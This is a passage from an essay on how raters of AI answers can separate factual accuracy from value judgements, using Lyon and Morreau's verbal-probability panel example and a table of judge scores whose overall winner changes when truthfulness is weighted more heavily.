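Some questions that sound factual are hard to separate from values. Schamberger observes that legislators responding to a pandemic or a financial crisis have to consider moral and empirical facts at the same time, and that good solutions involve subtle trade-offs between them. The answer to "Is ibuprofen safe with warfarin?" also depends on both how much the combination raises the risk of bleeding and how much risk is acceptable to relieve back pain. Two doctors could agree on the size of the risk but disagree on whether it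 is acceptable.

The developer could ask only how likely serious bleeding is. But values can affect even the words people use for probabilities. Lyon and Morreau (2017), in *The wisdom of collective grading*, imagine two members of a threat-assessment panel. Mr. Queasy, who would rather be safe than sorry, says there is a "good chance" of anything with a probability above 0.35. Ms. Breezy reserves the phrase for probabilities of at least 0.6, and calls anything up to 0.38 "unlikely".

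| | Threat X | Threat Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Queasy | 0.36, "good chance" | 0.62, "good chance" |
| Ms. Breezy | 0.61, "good chance" | 0.37, "unlikely" |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.495 |

Both call X a good chance, so it looks more probable from their words, but their estimates are slightly higher on average for Y. Differences in how cautious they are have changed the panel's verdict on a factual question.

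This kind of difference does less harm than one might expect. Lyon and Morreau simulated panels that had to pick the most probable of several events. The panels did well with verbal grades and only slightly better with precise probabilities. Making everyone use the words in the same way could make a panel much worse, probably because different cut-offs let some members give different grades to events with similar probabilities. However, the experts were simulated and didn't share a bias such as a preference for answers with headings.

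So the separation can be useful without being perfect. Raters could estimate how many patients in a thousand would suffer serious bleeding, and the developer, perhaps with advice from doctors and patients, could decide how many is too many. People with different values should then be able to give the same estimate, and a rater whose estimate is far off has made a mistake.

Someone still has to weigh accuracy against an answer's other qualities. Suppose a judge like the one in *ActiveUltraFeedback* scores the warfarin answers from 1 to 5 on four criteria, as follows.

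| | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Equal weights | Truthfulness counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished answer | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Blunt answer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.75 | 4.0 |

The polished answer wins on a simple average, and the blunt one wins if truthfulness counts twice. Both calculations use the same judgments about truth, so more accurate votes on truthfulness would not show which weights to use. When raters choose between whole answers, they apply their own unstated weights.

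Coyne acknowledges that his proposal leaves this question unresolved, but replies that any method that produces a single reward already weighs the qualities against one another, whether or not anyone has chosen the weights. He also suggests treating the weighting as a further task with its own role for raters. The developer could set the weights and ask raters to extend them, or a representative panel could have authority over them. Raters might also provide evidence about the weights, if there is a fact about what they should be. There may well be such a fact for a narrow goal such as preventing injuries, since researchers could in principle find out which weights lead to fewer injuries. It is much less clear what fact could determine how much weight to give a sympathetic opening.

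A developer could avoid setting weights by rejecting every answer that contains a dangerous error and comparing the rest for tone. Raters then don't have to trade warmth against safety, because the developer has already decided that no amount of warmth makes up for a dangerous error. The developer would also have to define which errors are dangerous, since some, such as a mistake about the price of paracetamol, presumably aren't.
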